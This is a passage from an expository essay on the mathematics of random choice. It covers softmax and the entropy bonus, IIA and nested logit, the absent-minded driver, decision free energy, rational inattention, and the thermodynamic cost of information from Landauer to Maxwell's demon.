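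How much this settles depends on why choice should be valuable. Pitis argues that it gives an agent flexibility, since an agent that makes its own choice can still adapt, while one facing an imposed gamble cannot. That is a good reason if the agent might learn something before it acts. In the example, the agent already knows all three utilities and nothing will change, so having B and C as well as A gives it no useful flexibility, yet the formula still values the menu at 0.32 more than A alone. Pitis concedes that the axioms do not explain why choice is valuable, and that the familiar reasons for random policies, such as exploration, do not lead to softmax or an entropy bonus. The axioms also do not determine the temperature.

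Pitis suggests a possible explanation but leaves it to later work. An agent that repeatedly takes the maximum of noisy estimates may end up with errors that are roughly Gumbel-distributed. If so, ordinary maximising would produce softmax choice.

A defender of argmax can also reject the one premise that rules it out, that B must be strictly more likely than C. When A is available, the agent has no reason to take either B or C, so it is hard to see why a rational agent should have to take B more often. Except when there are ties, argmax does satisfy a version of Value IIA, since the agent takes an action exactly when losing that action would leave it worse off. The theorem identifies what someone must believe to regard the Boltzmann rule as ideal, but the conflict with expected utility remains for anyone who thinks independence should cover an agent's own random choices.

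### Buses and paraphrases

When IIA holds, an economist can use it to predict demand for a product that does not exist yet, by estimating from existing products how people value its characteristics (University of Chicago lecture notes, *Conditional Logit Models*, 2023). Pitis sees a similar benefit in engineering, where a designer can add or remove actions without readjusting the agent's preferences among the rest.

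But a new option may be nearly the same as an old one. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection to Luce in 1960, and it became famous as the red bus/blue bus problem. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a blue bus, and the bus company adds a red bus on the same route. As Blavatskyy (2023) puts the objection, common sense suggests that the car should keep its 50% share and the two buses should get 25% each. Luce's rule must keep the odds between the car and the blue bus even, and the red bus is just as attractive, so each option gets a third. The rule therefore predicts that adding a bus that differs only in color will make a third of the drivers give up their cars.

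The error arises because the random utility model gives each option its own independent fluctuation. Whatever makes someone favour the blue bus on a given morning, such as a lack of parking in town, makes them favour the red bus equally. If the two buses share the same fluctuation, the car is still chosen half the time. This problem didn't arise with the tray of drinks because every drink had the same number of copies.

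In Pitis's version, a language model chooses among 11 answers of equal value. Ten are paraphrases of one another, and the eleventh makes a different point. The Boltzmann rule gives each answer a probability of 1/11, so the model makes the first point 91% of the time and the second 9%. Changing the temperature does not help, because the utilities are equal. Near-duplicates also cause trouble in training. Pitis cites work by Xu and colleagues in which a reward model that assumes IIA systematically misranks answers when one category contains many near-duplicates.

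McFadden's repair, from 1978, is the nested logit model. It sorts similar options into groups, or nests, and chooses in two stages. Each nest $k$ has its own temperature $T_k$ for choices within it, and a temperature $T_0$ governs the choice between nests:

$$V_k = T_k \ln \sum_{a \in k} e^{EU(a)/T_k}, \qquad \pi(k) \propto e^{V_k/T_0}$$

The first formula is the value of a menu with the entropy bonus, so a nest with more members still gets some credit for its size. The ratio of the two temperatures determines how much. For the ten paraphrases:

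| $T_k$ as a share of $T_0$ | Chance of some paraphrase | Chance of the distinct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 9% |
| 1/2 | 76% | 24% |
| 1/10 | 56% | 44% |
| Approaching 0 | 50% | 50% |

The first row is the ordinary Boltzmann rule. In the last row, the agent treats the paraphrases as a single option. IIA still holds within each nest but no longer across nests.

This repair requires someone to decide which options belong together and how closely. A default policy can make the same correction, but someone must still judge beforehand which answers are really the same. If the agent starts with a probability of 1/20 for each paraphrase and 1/2 for the distinct answer, and multiplies these by the exponentials of utility, equal utilities leave the original 50–50 split unchanged.

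### The absent-minded driver

So far expected utility theory has given a fully informed agent no reason to randomise, but forgetting can provide one. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) shows this with a well-known puzzle. A driver in a bar plans the trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. A driver who passes both reaches a motel, worth 1. The exits look identical, and at each one the driver cannot remember whether there was an earlier one.

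A fixed plan must give the same instruction at both exits. "Exit" ends in disaster and "continue" ends at the motel, so the best fixed plan is worth 1, and no fixed plan ever gets the driver home. Suppose the driver instead continues with probability $p$ at each exit, making a fresh random draw each time. The driver gets home with probability $p(1-p)$ and reaches the motel with probability $p^2$, so the plan is worth

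$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

A coin toss at each exit gives 1.25. The maximum is at $p = 2/3$, where the plan is worth 4/3.

The same probability $p$ applies twice on one journey, so expected utility is not linear in $p$, and a random plan can beat both fixed ones. Randomising once in the bar to pick one of the two fixed plans would not help, because it only averages their payoffs of 0 and 1.

Piccione and Rubinstein repeat a 1957 proof that randomising can be strictly better than every fixed plan only when the agent may face the same situation twice in one run without knowing it. An agent with other kinds of memory loss, such as forgetting what it once knew or did, still has a fixed plan at least as good as any random one. The driver is also not allowed any reminder. Moving a coin from one pocket to the other at the first exit would be enough to get home every time, for a payoff of 4.

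The driver randomises because doing so maximises expected utility, and would still randomise if deliberation made no errors and used no resources. This differs from the randomness that comes with a temperature. Doubling all the payoffs leaves the best $p$ at 2/3. A Boltzmann rule applied to the two fixed plans, worth 1 and 0, also gives 2/3 at a temperature of 1.44, but only by coincidence. With doubled payoffs at that temperature, the rule would have the driver continue 80% of the time, and as the temperature fell it would approach always continuing.

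The puzzle became controversial because the driver seems to have a reason to abandon the plan on the road. A driver who follows the 2/3 plan reaches the second exit on two trips out of three, so on seeing an exit, the driver seems justified in assigning probability 0.6 to its being the first. Piccione and Rubinstein show that if the driver recalculates the best $p$ with this belief, the answer is 1/3, although nothing has changed since the driver made the plan at the bar. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations do differ between planning and reaching an exit, but that there is no paradox.

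The recalculation changes $p$ at both exits together. If the driver instead decides only about the current exit, and assumes the other decision follows the 2/3 plan, then exiting is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein likewise find that the best plan is consistent when they treat the driver at different moments as separate decision makers. The tie is another sign that the 2/3 probability does not come from a temperature. With both actions worth 1.6, a Boltzmann rule would continue half the time at any temperature, which is a worse plan.

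### Can a trader exploit a random chooser?

The diner with circular tastes in pizza loses money because no utility function fits those tastes. A Boltzmann chooser can also lose money to a trader who keeps offering trades, even though it has a consistent utility function.

Suppose utility is in dollars, $T$ is one dollar, and the agent has a slice of pizza. A trader offers to swap it for an identical slice for a fee of \$1.28. Accepting is worth \$1.28 less than refusing, so the agent accepts about 22% of the time and loses 28 cents per offer on average. That fee is roughly the most profitable one for the trader. After a thousand offers, the agent has lost about \$278 and still has one slice. Unlike the pizza diner, the agent isn't certain to lose money on any single offer, but it is nearly certain to lose a large amount over many offers.

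Part of this comes from treating identical slices as independent options, the same mistake as with the buses. If the same fluctuation applied to both slices, they would differ only in the fee, and the agent would always refuse. A nested model with a very low temperature for identical goods gives the same result.

The case of two different slices with equal average value is harder to judge. If the fluctuations are real changes in taste, as they may be in McFadden's population, an agent that pays \$1.28 to get onion instead of mushroom wants onion at least that much more at that moment, and the trader has provided a service. If the fluctuations are errors, the agent gets nothing of value for its money. An observer who sees only the trades cannot tell whether the fluctuations are changes in taste or errors.

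An agent that makes errors can protect itself by deciding once, for the whole series of offers, whether to stay with the trader. Leaving costs nothing, while staying for a thousand offers costs \$278 on average. If the agent can stick to that single choice, the same Boltzmann rule at the same temperature will make it leave almost every time, because the stakes are hundreds of times larger than $T$. The trader's profit therefore depends on the agent deciding on each offer separately.

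An entropy bonus reverses that advice. With the bonus, the agent values the chance to accept or refuse each offer at about 25 cents, even though it loses 28 cents on average. It therefore values a thousand offers at about \$246 and will almost certainly stay. By its own values, the choices are worth the money it loses, much as someone might pay to play a game. This defence works only if the agent values choosing for its own sake, which Pitis's theorem assumes but does not explain. If a designer added the bonus only to vary the agent's behaviour, the average loss of \$278 over a thousand offers is a real loss.

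## Decision free energy and the price of deliberation

The entropy bonus rewards an agent for choosing at random, but the axioms behind it do not explain why an agent should value randomness. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun start from nearly the same mathematics but treat the extra term as a penalty for deliberation. In their theory, deliberation moves an agent away from its default policy, and the penalty grows as it moves further. Its choices stay partly random because removing the remaining randomness would add more to the penalty than to expected utility.

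In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) give the example of an antelope choosing which way to flee. The predator would probably eat it before it had considered every path.

### Why the cost is a logarithm

Ortega and Braun describe deliberation as narrowing down a set of options. They assume that the cost of narrowing depends only on how probable the remaining options were beforehand, and that less probable options cost more to reach. They also assume that narrowing in two steps costs the same in total as narrowing in one.

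Suppose the default makes A, B and C equally likely. An agent can settle on A directly, which had a probability of 1/3. Or it can first rule out C, leaving a pair that had a probability of 2/3, and then rule out B, leaving an action with a probability of 1/2 within that pair. If $f(p)$ is the cost of narrowing to options with probability $p$, then $f(2/3) + f(1/2) = f(1/3)$. The probabilities multiply while the costs add, and only a logarithm turns multiplication into addition:

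$$f(p) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log p$$

In nats, the two steps come to 0.41 and 0.69, and the direct route to 1.10. Each nat offsets 1/β units of utility, where β is the inverse temperature, so a nat offsets one unit at β = 1 and a tenth of a unit at β = 10.

An agent may also stop deliberating before settling on a single action. The cost is then the KL divergence of its new policy from the default, divided by β. This divergence is the log ratio of each action's new probability to its default probability, averaged over the new policy.

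### The best policy and its value

Write $\pi_0$ for the default policy. The decision free energy of a policy $\pi$ is

$$F(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,EU(a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The policy that maximises it multiplies each default probability by an exponential of utility:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta EU(a)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta EU(a)}$$

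To see why, take the logarithm of the first formula and solve for utility:

$$EU(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_0(a)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z$$

Substituting this into the definition of $F$ cancels the default policy and leaves

$$F(\pi) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same. So $\pi^*$ is the single best policy, and its decision free energy is (1/β) log $Z$.

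With a uniform default, $\pi^*$ is the ordinary Boltzmann rule. At β = 1, four policies for the actions worth 10, 9 and 5 compare as follows:

| Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected utility | Information cost (nats) | Decision free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (default) | 8.00 | 0 | 8.00 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 9.20 | 0.20 | 9.00 |
| 0.73, 0.27, 0.005 (Boltzmann) | 9.71 | 0.49 | 9.22 |
| 1, 0, 0 (argmax) | 10.00 | 1.10 | 8.90 |

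Argmax has the highest expected utility, but it uses 0.61 more nats of information than the Boltzmann policy to gain 0.29 units of utility. The best policy approaches argmax as β rises, because the penalty per nat shrinks, and it approaches the agent's default as β falls to zero.

With the entropy bonus, the same menu was worth 10.32, which is log 3 (1.10) more than its decision free energy. That difference is the same for every policy on the menu, so it changes how much the agent wants to face the choice but not what it does once there. Decision free energy can never exceed the utility of the best action, because $Z$ is an average of the exponentials instead of their sum.

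The trader from the earlier example offers to swap identical slices of pizza for \$1.28. With the entropy bonus, the agent valued each offer at about 25 cents and would have stayed for a thousand of them. If its default is instead to accept half the time, and its randomness comes from costly deliberation, each offer is worth about minus 45 cents (28 cents in lost money and 17 in deliberation), so the agent would rather leave.

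A non-uniform default acts as a habit. Suppose an agent takes B 80% of the time by default, and A and C 10% each. At β = 1 it still takes B 75% of the time, although A is better. At β = 3 it takes A 72% of the time. An action with zero probability under the default keeps zero probability at any β, because the rule multiplies the default probability by an exponential. Developers use a penalty of the same form when they train language models, with the starting model as the default.

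### A choice without a full comparison

The formula for $\pi^*$ seems to require more work than argmax, since $Z$ includes the utility of every action. Ortega and colleagues show that an agent can choose with exactly these probabilities without computing $Z$, by a standard method called rejection sampling. The agent needs a target utility $U^*$ at least as high as that of the best action, and then does the following:

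1. Draw an action from the default policy.
2. Work out that action's utility, $U$.
3. Accept the action with probability exp(β($U$ − $U^*$)).
4. If it is not accepted, forget it and return to the first step.

In the example, let $U^*$ be 10 and β be 1. The agent accepts A whenever it draws it, B 37% of the time and C 0.7% of the time. It is equally likely to draw each action, so a round ends in A with probability 0.333, in B with probability 0.123 and in C with probability 0.002. The agent therefore ends up choosing A 73% of the time, B 27% and C 0.5%. A round ends with an acceptance 46% of the time, so the agent needs 1/0.46, or about 2.2, draws on average. The average is 1 when β is zero, because the agent accepts whatever it draws first. It is 2.6 at β = 2 and approaches 3 as β grows.

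With three actions this saves almost nothing over checking them all. Ortega and colleagues simulate a larger problem with one million policies. An argmax agent with no clues about which policy is best has to evaluate all of them to be sure of finding it. Their bounded agent inspects policies at random and stops when it finds one that is good enough, usually after inspecting only a small part of the set. The number it has to inspect hardly depends on the size of the set. To have a 99% chance of finding a policy in the top 1%, it needs 459 random draws, whether there are a million policies or a billion.

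The sampler depends on a good target. If the agent does not know that the best action is worth 10 and sets $U^*$ to 12, it chooses with the same probabilities but needs 16 draws on average, far more than the three needed to check every action. If it sets $U^*$ to 9, it accepts A and B whenever it draws them, so it takes each about half the time. An agent with a low target is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for an option that is good enough.

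### The same formula for luck and opponents

The value (1/β) log $Z$ can also describe events the agent does not control. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, apply it to decision trees whose branching points can be the agent's choices, chance events or an opponent's moves. They give each branching point its own β. At a chance point, the agent's beliefs about what will happen take the place of the default policy.

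Take the walker who can leave the umbrella at home and get 0 if it rains, with probability 0.6, or 10 if it stays dry. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather. The value of leaving it depends on the β that the walker assigns to the weather:

| β for the weather | Value of leaving the umbrella | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity | 0 | Take it |
| −0.1 | 2.9 | Take it |
| 0 | 4 | Take it |
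| 0.1 | 5.2 | Leave it |
| Infinity | 10 | Leave it |

When β is zero, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A very large negative β gives worst-case planning, the usual way to plan against a skilled opponent in a zero-sum game. A very large positive β gives best-case planning, which assumes that chance events will go the agent's way. Backgammon needs all three settings, because a player should maximise at their own moves, average over the dice, and assume the worst at the opponent's moves.

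Ortega and Braun suggest that a mildly negative β can explain why people avoid gambles with unknown odds, a pattern Daniel Ellsberg made famous. They find the Allais choices harder to explain, and propose that β might change with the context. If β can be reset for each gamble, the theory can fit many different choices, so a good fit is weak evidence for it.

A positive β at the agent's own choices represents the resources it can use, while β at a chance point represents its optimism or pessimism. The same formula covers both cases, but it does not imply that a pessimistic agent thinks less than an optimistic one.

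Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, connect the two uses by proving that maximising decision free energy is the same as playing against an imaginary adversary. The agent picks a policy, and the adversary then subtracts an amount from each action's payoff, under a penalty that grows exponentially with that amount. The adversary's best reply is to subtract most from the actions that the agent has favoured most relative to its default. In the three-action example, it subtracts 0.78 from A's payoff and adds 0.22 to B's and 4.22 to C's, so that every action is worth 9.22. The agent spreads its choices because relying on any one action would lead the adversary to subtract more from it. Caution about the environment is therefore a second possible reason for randomness, unrelated to limited computing.

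### When the agent also chooses its default

So far the default has been a given. In the theory of rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims introduced, it comes out of the agent's own planning. A rationally inattentive agent does not know the payoffs of its actions, can learn about them in any way it likes, and pays for each nat of information. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, solve this problem for an agent choosing among a fixed set of actions. If the actions' true payoffs turn out to be $v_1, v_2$ and so on, the agent takes action $i$ with probability

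$$P_i(v) = \frac{P_i^0\,e^{v_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j P_j^0\,e^{v_j/\lambda}}$$

Here λ, the price of information, acts as the temperature. The default $P_i^0$ is the probability of action $i$ averaged over all the situations the agent might face. Matějka and McKay show that the agent chooses these averages to maximise the expected value of λ log $Z$.

Suppose the walker with the umbrella can look at the sky, check a forecast or ask a neighbour before leaving. The best strategy depends on the price of a nat:

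| Price of a nat | Takes umbrella when it will rain | Takes umbrella when it will stay dry | Average, used as the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| 2 | 95% | 12% | 62% |
| 5 | 87% | 48% | 72% |
| 12.4 or more | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At a price of 5, the information raises the walker's expected payoff from 5 to about 5.65 and costs 0.45. Above a price of about 12.3, no information is worth buying, so the walker takes the umbrella every day without looking outside.

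If an agent knows that A is always worth 10, B 9 and C 5, its best default is to take A every time, which needs no information and involves no randomness. Matějka and McKay note that an agent never chooses an action that is worse than another in every situation. The Boltzmann rule returns if the agent knows that the three payoffs are 10, 9 and 5 but doesn't know which action has which. It then has no reason to favour any action in advance, so the default is uniform. In this theory, randomness comes from not knowing each action's payoff. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (Engh, 2025) adds a cost of identifying what each option is, which extends the theory to people who end up with plainly inferior options.

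An optimised default also solves the problem of the red and blue buses. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) explains that an agent gains nothing by telling the two buses apart, provided it knows beforehand that they are equally good. Adding the second bus therefore leaves the share of other transport unchanged, as Debreu thought it should. An extra option can also make an existing one more popular, because it can change what the agent finds worth learning. This cannot happen in a model that only adds random noise to fixed utilities.

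### A consumer with limited capacity

Economics textbooks assume that a consumer buys the best bundle of goods it can afford. In *Choice at Finite Capacity*, Bhandari (2026) replaces this consumer with one that maximises decision free energy over bundles. Its purchases converge on the textbook ones as β goes to infinity and on habit as β goes to zero.

In Bhandari's worked example, a consumer has 3 units of money for two goods that each cost 1. The best affordable bundle is 1.25 of the first good and 1.75 of the second. A consumer whose habit centres on one of each buys an average of 1.13 of the first and 1.16 of the second at β = 1/4, and 1.25 and 1.74 at β = 64.

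The main result concerns the law of compensated demand, under which a consumer buys less of a good when its price rises, if the consumer is also given enough money to make up for the lost purchasing power. Textbooks derive the law from rational maximising. In Bhandari's model, a higher price lowers the exponent of every bundle in proportion to how much of the good it contains, which shifts probability towards bundles with less of it. The shift is proportional to how much the consumer's purchases of that good vary. The proof needs almost no conditions on the utility function, so Bhandari concludes that the law comes from the limits on money and information and does not require rational preferences.

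That conclusion is somewhat too strong. The consumer can have almost any tastes, but its choices must still follow the exponential rule for some utility function, and Bhandari derives that rule from optimal use of limited information. Bhandari acknowledges that economists dispute this way of penalizing information use. The example is also flawed. In the version without a habit, average purchases match the textbook bundle at every β only because the model allows negative quantities. At β = 1/4, the consumer's purchase of the first good is negative about a fifth of the time.

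### Free energy in active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses "free energy" for two other quantities, both from active inference, a theory in which the brain perceives and acts by improving its predictions of what it will sense. Ortega and Lee list Friston's work among approaches similar to their own, and the mathematics overlaps.

*Variational free energy* scores a belief about the hidden causes of an observation, and lower is better. It equals the negative logarithm of the observation's probability plus the KL divergence of the belief from the one given by Bayes' rule. Suppose a walker puts the chance of rain at 60% and sees dark clouds, which appear before 90% of rainy walks and 30% of dry ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance of rain is now 82%. Keeping the old belief gives a variational free energy of 0.54 nats, and updating lowers it to 0.42. The calculation involves no choice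 of action and no utilities.

In one special case, decision free energy is exactly variational free energy with the sign reversed. This happens when the default policy is the belief before the observation, utility is the logarithm of the observation's probability given each cause, and β is 1. Then $\pi^*$ is the Bayesian belief after the observation.

*Expected free energy* scores a plan, and again lower is better. A plan scores well if the agent expects the plan to lead to observations it prefers, and also if it expects to learn about hidden causes. An agent that minimises expected free energy may therefore investigate something even when no later choice depends on it, whereas an agent that maximises decision free energy values information only as far as it improves later choices.

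Agents in Friston's models choose among plans with a Boltzmann rule, whose inverse temperature he calls *precision*. Precision has the same place in the formula as β, but it represents the agent's confidence in its own plans, which the agent infers from experience. Friston connects it with dopamine. In Ortega and Braun's theory, β is a limit on the agent's resources, and the agent does not reason about it. Friston also uses "precision" for the reliability of a sensory signal, which is not a temperature of choice.

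### Does KL divergence measure effort?

The rejection sampler makes it possible to compare the information cost with a count of work. When the target $U^*$ equals the best utility, the average number of draws satisfies

$$\log(\text{draws}) = D(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_0) + \beta\,(U^* - \text{expected utility})$$

For A, B and C at β = 1, this is 0.49 + 0.29 = 0.78 nats, which corresponds to 2.2 draws. The divergence is therefore a lower bound on the logarithm of the expected number of draws, and the bound can be very loose. With one action worth 10 and a thousand worth 5, still at β = 1, the divergence is 0.51 nats, almost the same as with three actions, but the sampler needs 129 draws on average. A cleverer search would not help much, because an agent without any clues has to inspect roughly 13% of the actions to find the good one 13% of the time.

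Another difficulty is that the time and electricity an agent uses grow with the number of draws, not with its logarithm. Going from 100 draws to 200 adds the same 0.69 nats as going from one million to two million, although the second step takes ten thousand times as many extra draws.

The divergence also doesn't measure how hard it is to evaluate an action. For a chess player choosing between two moves with no initial preference, the divergence is at most one bit, whether it takes a second or an hour to see which move is better. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how the divergence relates to the time and memory that computer scientists usually measure.

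Matějka and McKay describe a setting in which information is a more realistic measure of the effort of deliberation. If an agent learns by asking any yes-or-no questions it likes, the information it acquires is proportional to the number of questions it needs on average. To find one good action among 1,001, it can ask whether the action is in the first half of the list, keep halving the list, and finish in about ten questions. The sampler takes far longer because it can check only one action at a time.

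Experiments support this restriction. Maćkowiak and colleagues discuss studies in which people judge which of two colours is more common among the balls on a screen. A 49 to 51 split is much harder to judge than a 10 to 90 split, but an entropy-based cost makes the two tasks equally difficult because each has the same two possible answers. They also cite an experiment in which people made more errors when a signal appeared in an unusual place, although the entropy cost predicts no difference. They suggest that the cost would fit better if people could ask someone which colour was more common instead of having to look and count.

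The exponential formula depends on the choice of information cost. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for given beliefs, other information costs can produce the choice probabilities of any model that adds random noise to utilities. KL divergence is a good measure of how selective an agent has been, but it measures effort only when the agent can obtain information as freely as in the game of yes-or-no questions.

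### Who solves the problem, and what fixes β?

Maximising utility minus a cost is still maximising, which itself takes effort. Deliberating about how much to deliberate would take more effort, and deciding how long to spend on that would take more again, without end.

Ortega and Braun reply that the agent does not solve this problem, but searches at random for the best option until its resources run out, without considering its own limits. Ortega and Lee add that only an outside observer sees a trade-off, because the interrupted search looks as if it had maximised decision free energy. The rejection sampler supports this reply, since it follows the formula without calculating a divergence. But somebody still has to supply β and the target, and not every interrupted search follows the formula.

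Ortega and Braun discuss a search that draws a fixed number of options and keeps the best. They prove that its results approach those of the Boltzmann rule as β and the number of draws increase together, and conclude that β can stand for the number of samples. The proof is weak support for that conclusion, because both methods almost always choose the best option when β and the number of draws are large. With few draws, their results differ. The better of two draws from A, B and C is A 56% of the time, B 33% and C 11%, while the Boltzmann rule at β = 2 gives 88%, 12% and 0.004%. Keeping the better of two draws also gives C the same 11% however bad C is, because the method uses only the ranking of the options.

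Rational inattention needs a different reply because its agent appears to choose optimally what not to learn. Maćkowiak and colleagues treat the theory as an "as-if" model, which describes the behaviour of people who have found a good strategy through experience, evolution or a single careful effort. They expect it to fit repeated decisions best, such as those of a manager who reads hundreds of job applications, and to fit badly when a driver must react to a car ahead suddenly spinning out of control.

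Habit formation can find the best default. Suppose the walker who pays 5 per nat starts with an even default and keeps resetting it to how often they have taken the umbrella. The default moves to 55% after the first round and 58% after the second, and eventually settles at the optimal 72%. The walker never has to solve for the best default, but they still have to gather information optimally within each round.

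β can be a fixed exchange rate, or it can follow from a fixed limit on information. The two give the same choices in any one problem but respond differently when the stakes change. Suppose A, B and C become worth 20, 18 and 10. With a fixed rate of one unit per nat, the agent increases its deliberation from 0.49 to 0.73 nats and takes A 88% of the time instead of 73%. With a fixed limit of 0.49 nats, it can't deliberate more, so β falls to 1/2 and it still takes A 73% of the time. Matějka and McKay prefer a fixed rate because it lets people give a decision more attention when more is at stake.

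Experimenters could therefore tell the two apart by raising the stakes, but not from choices at a single level of stakes. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) estimates the price of information empirically and allows it to vary with circumstances. Such an estimate shows how strongly people's choices respond to payoffs, but not whether time, memory, fatigue or fuel sets the price. Physics sets a minimum energy, in joules, for processing information, but the theory has no rule for converting joules into utility.

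## What choosing costs in physical energy

The physical minimum for processing information is a price for erasing it, not for acquiring or using it.

### Landauer's bound and Maxwell's demon

Landauer's bound sets the minimum energy needed to make a choice. Erasing one bit releases at least $kT \ln 2$ of heat, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and $T$ is the physical temperature of the surroundings. At 300 K, a warm room, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

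The bound follows from the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of an isolated system tends not to fall. A memory cell that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has one bit of entropy, which *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (Ebtekar and Hutter, 2023) gives as 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin. Resetting the cell to 0, whatever it held before, removes that entropy from the memory, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. The entropy they gain from heat equals the heat divided by their temperature, so at 300 kelvin the reset must release at least 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ × 300 joules, or about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

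For over a century, James Clerk Maxwell's thought experiment seemed to offer a way around the second law. A tiny "demon" watches a partitioned box of gas. It opens a door in the partition for molecules coming from the left and shuts it against those coming from the right, until all the gas is on the right. The compressed gas can then push a piston, so the demon seems to turn the heat of the room into useful work with no other effect.

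Leo Szilard reduced the problem to a single molecule. The demon's cycle then has four steps:

1. Slide a partition into the middle of the box.
2. Find out which half the molecule is in, and record the answer as one bit.
3. Let the molecule push the partition into the empty half, drawing heat from the room. This yields up to $kT \ln 2$ of work.
4. Clear the record, which takes at least $kT \ln 2$ of work.

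Over a full cycle, the demon can at best extract as much work as it uses. Zurek, in *Algorithmic randomness, physical entropy, measurements, and the Demon of Choice*, stresses that the measurement in step 2 can in principle be done without dissipating energy, although physicists long assumed otherwise. A demon with a large blank memory can temporarily extract more work than it uses, because it can put off step 4 until the memory is full.

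Zurek also considers a demon that keeps only its lucky results. Suppose it places the partition so that the left compartment is an eighth of the box. If the molecule is there, the expansion yields 3 units of work, where one unit is $kT \ln 2$. Clearing the demon's one-bit record uses 1 unit, which leaves a gain of 2. If the molecule is in the large compartment, the expansion yields only 0.19 units, and the demon loses 0.81 after clearing the record. This happens seven times in eight, so the demon loses 0.46 units per cycle on average.

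The demon would gain net work if it could undo every unlucky measurement, because that would blank its memory without an erasure. But if it leaves the partition in place, the molecule is still in the large compartment, so the demon will measure again, get the same result and repeat the cycle forever. If it removes the partition first, the molecule moves and the record no longer matches its position, so the demon can't undo the measurement and has to erase the record. Its best option is to save a long run of results and compress them before erasing, which reduces the work of erasure to 0.54 units per measurement, exactly the average work it gains.

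### Choosing one action out of 1,024

Suppose an agent's default policy gives 1,024 actions equal probability. Choosing one moves its policy 10 bits from the default, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the agent stores the choice and later erases it to make room for the next one, the erasure releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat per bit, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules in total.

Finding the answer can take more energy than this minimum for storing it. If only one of the 1,024 actions is acceptable, an agent that draws actions at random and forgets each rejected one needs 1,024 draws on average. Erasing a 10-bit label after each draw releases at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules of heat in total, about a thousand times that minimum. In principle, a computer can avoid most erasures by running its intermediate steps backwards instead of overwriting them, but ordinary computers overwrite data constantly.

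Real brains and chips use vastly more energy than the bound. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, use round figures of 20 watts for a human brain and 250 billion arithmetic operations per joule for a graphics chip (GPU) of the kind that trains AI models. On those figures:

| | Energy (joules) | Multiple of the 10-bit minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing 10 bits at Landauer's bound | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1 |
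| One arithmetic operation on a GPU | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 140 million |
| One second of a human brain | 20 | 7 × 10²⁰ |

The comparison is rough, since a brain does many other things in that second. Some cellular machinery comes far closer to the bound. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (Fiderer, Barth and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that ribosomes, which assemble proteins from genetic instructions, use at most about ten times the minimum energy for simple decoding.

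Landauer's bound is too small to explain why people's choices are noisy. If electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the minimum energy for one nat of information costs about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ dollars. An agent that paid only this for deliberation would have a choice temperature of 2 × 10⁻²⁸ dollars, and its choices would be indistinguishable from argmax. Other things, such as time, attention or the energy that real hardware wastes, limit deliberation far more in practice.

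### Three ways to tidy part of the world

An agent usually chooses an action to change something outside itself. The essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations to a small set of targets, even if disturbed on the way. Builders, for example, turn materials scattered in countless different ways into much the same house.

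"Many states into one" cannot describe the whole world, because the microscopic laws of motion are reversible. The exact state of an isolated system at one time determines its exact state at any earlier time, so two different starting states can never lead to the same final state. Suppose a robot finds a toy in one of eight places and puts it in a box, and the eight possible starting states differ only in the toy's position. Even if the toy ends up in the same state each time, the eight final states must differ somewhere outside the toy, because each final state has to determine where the toy had been.

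Daniel C, in a 2025 essay for the forum LessWrong that grew out of work with Aram Ebtekar, describes three ways an agent can meet this requirement. It can release heat, fill its own memory, or spend information it already has. For the toy, which starts with three bits of entropy, they compare as follows:

| Method | Entropy of the toy (bits) | Entropy of the robot's memory (bits) | Entropy added to the surroundings (bits) |
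|---|---|---|---|
| Release heat | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 3 |
| Fill memory | 3 → 0 | 0 → 3 | 0 |
| Spend information | 3 → 0 | 3 → 3 | 0 |

When the robot releases heat, it takes at least 9 × 10⁻²¹ joules to pass the difference between the eight cases into the motion of air molecules. The robot can instead fill its memory, as Maxwell's demon does, by looking for the toy and recording where it was.

In the last row of the table, the robot seems to need no energy to tidy up, but it uses up the correct record it already has of where the toy is. The toy and the record have three bits of entropy each, but they are the same three bits, so together they have three, not six. After the robot tidies up, the toy has none and the record still has three, so the total is unchanged. The record now shows only where the toy used to be, so it doesn't help with the next toy. Daniel C points out that filling memory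 amounts to the same process with a measurement first, because the robot copies the information and then uses it up.

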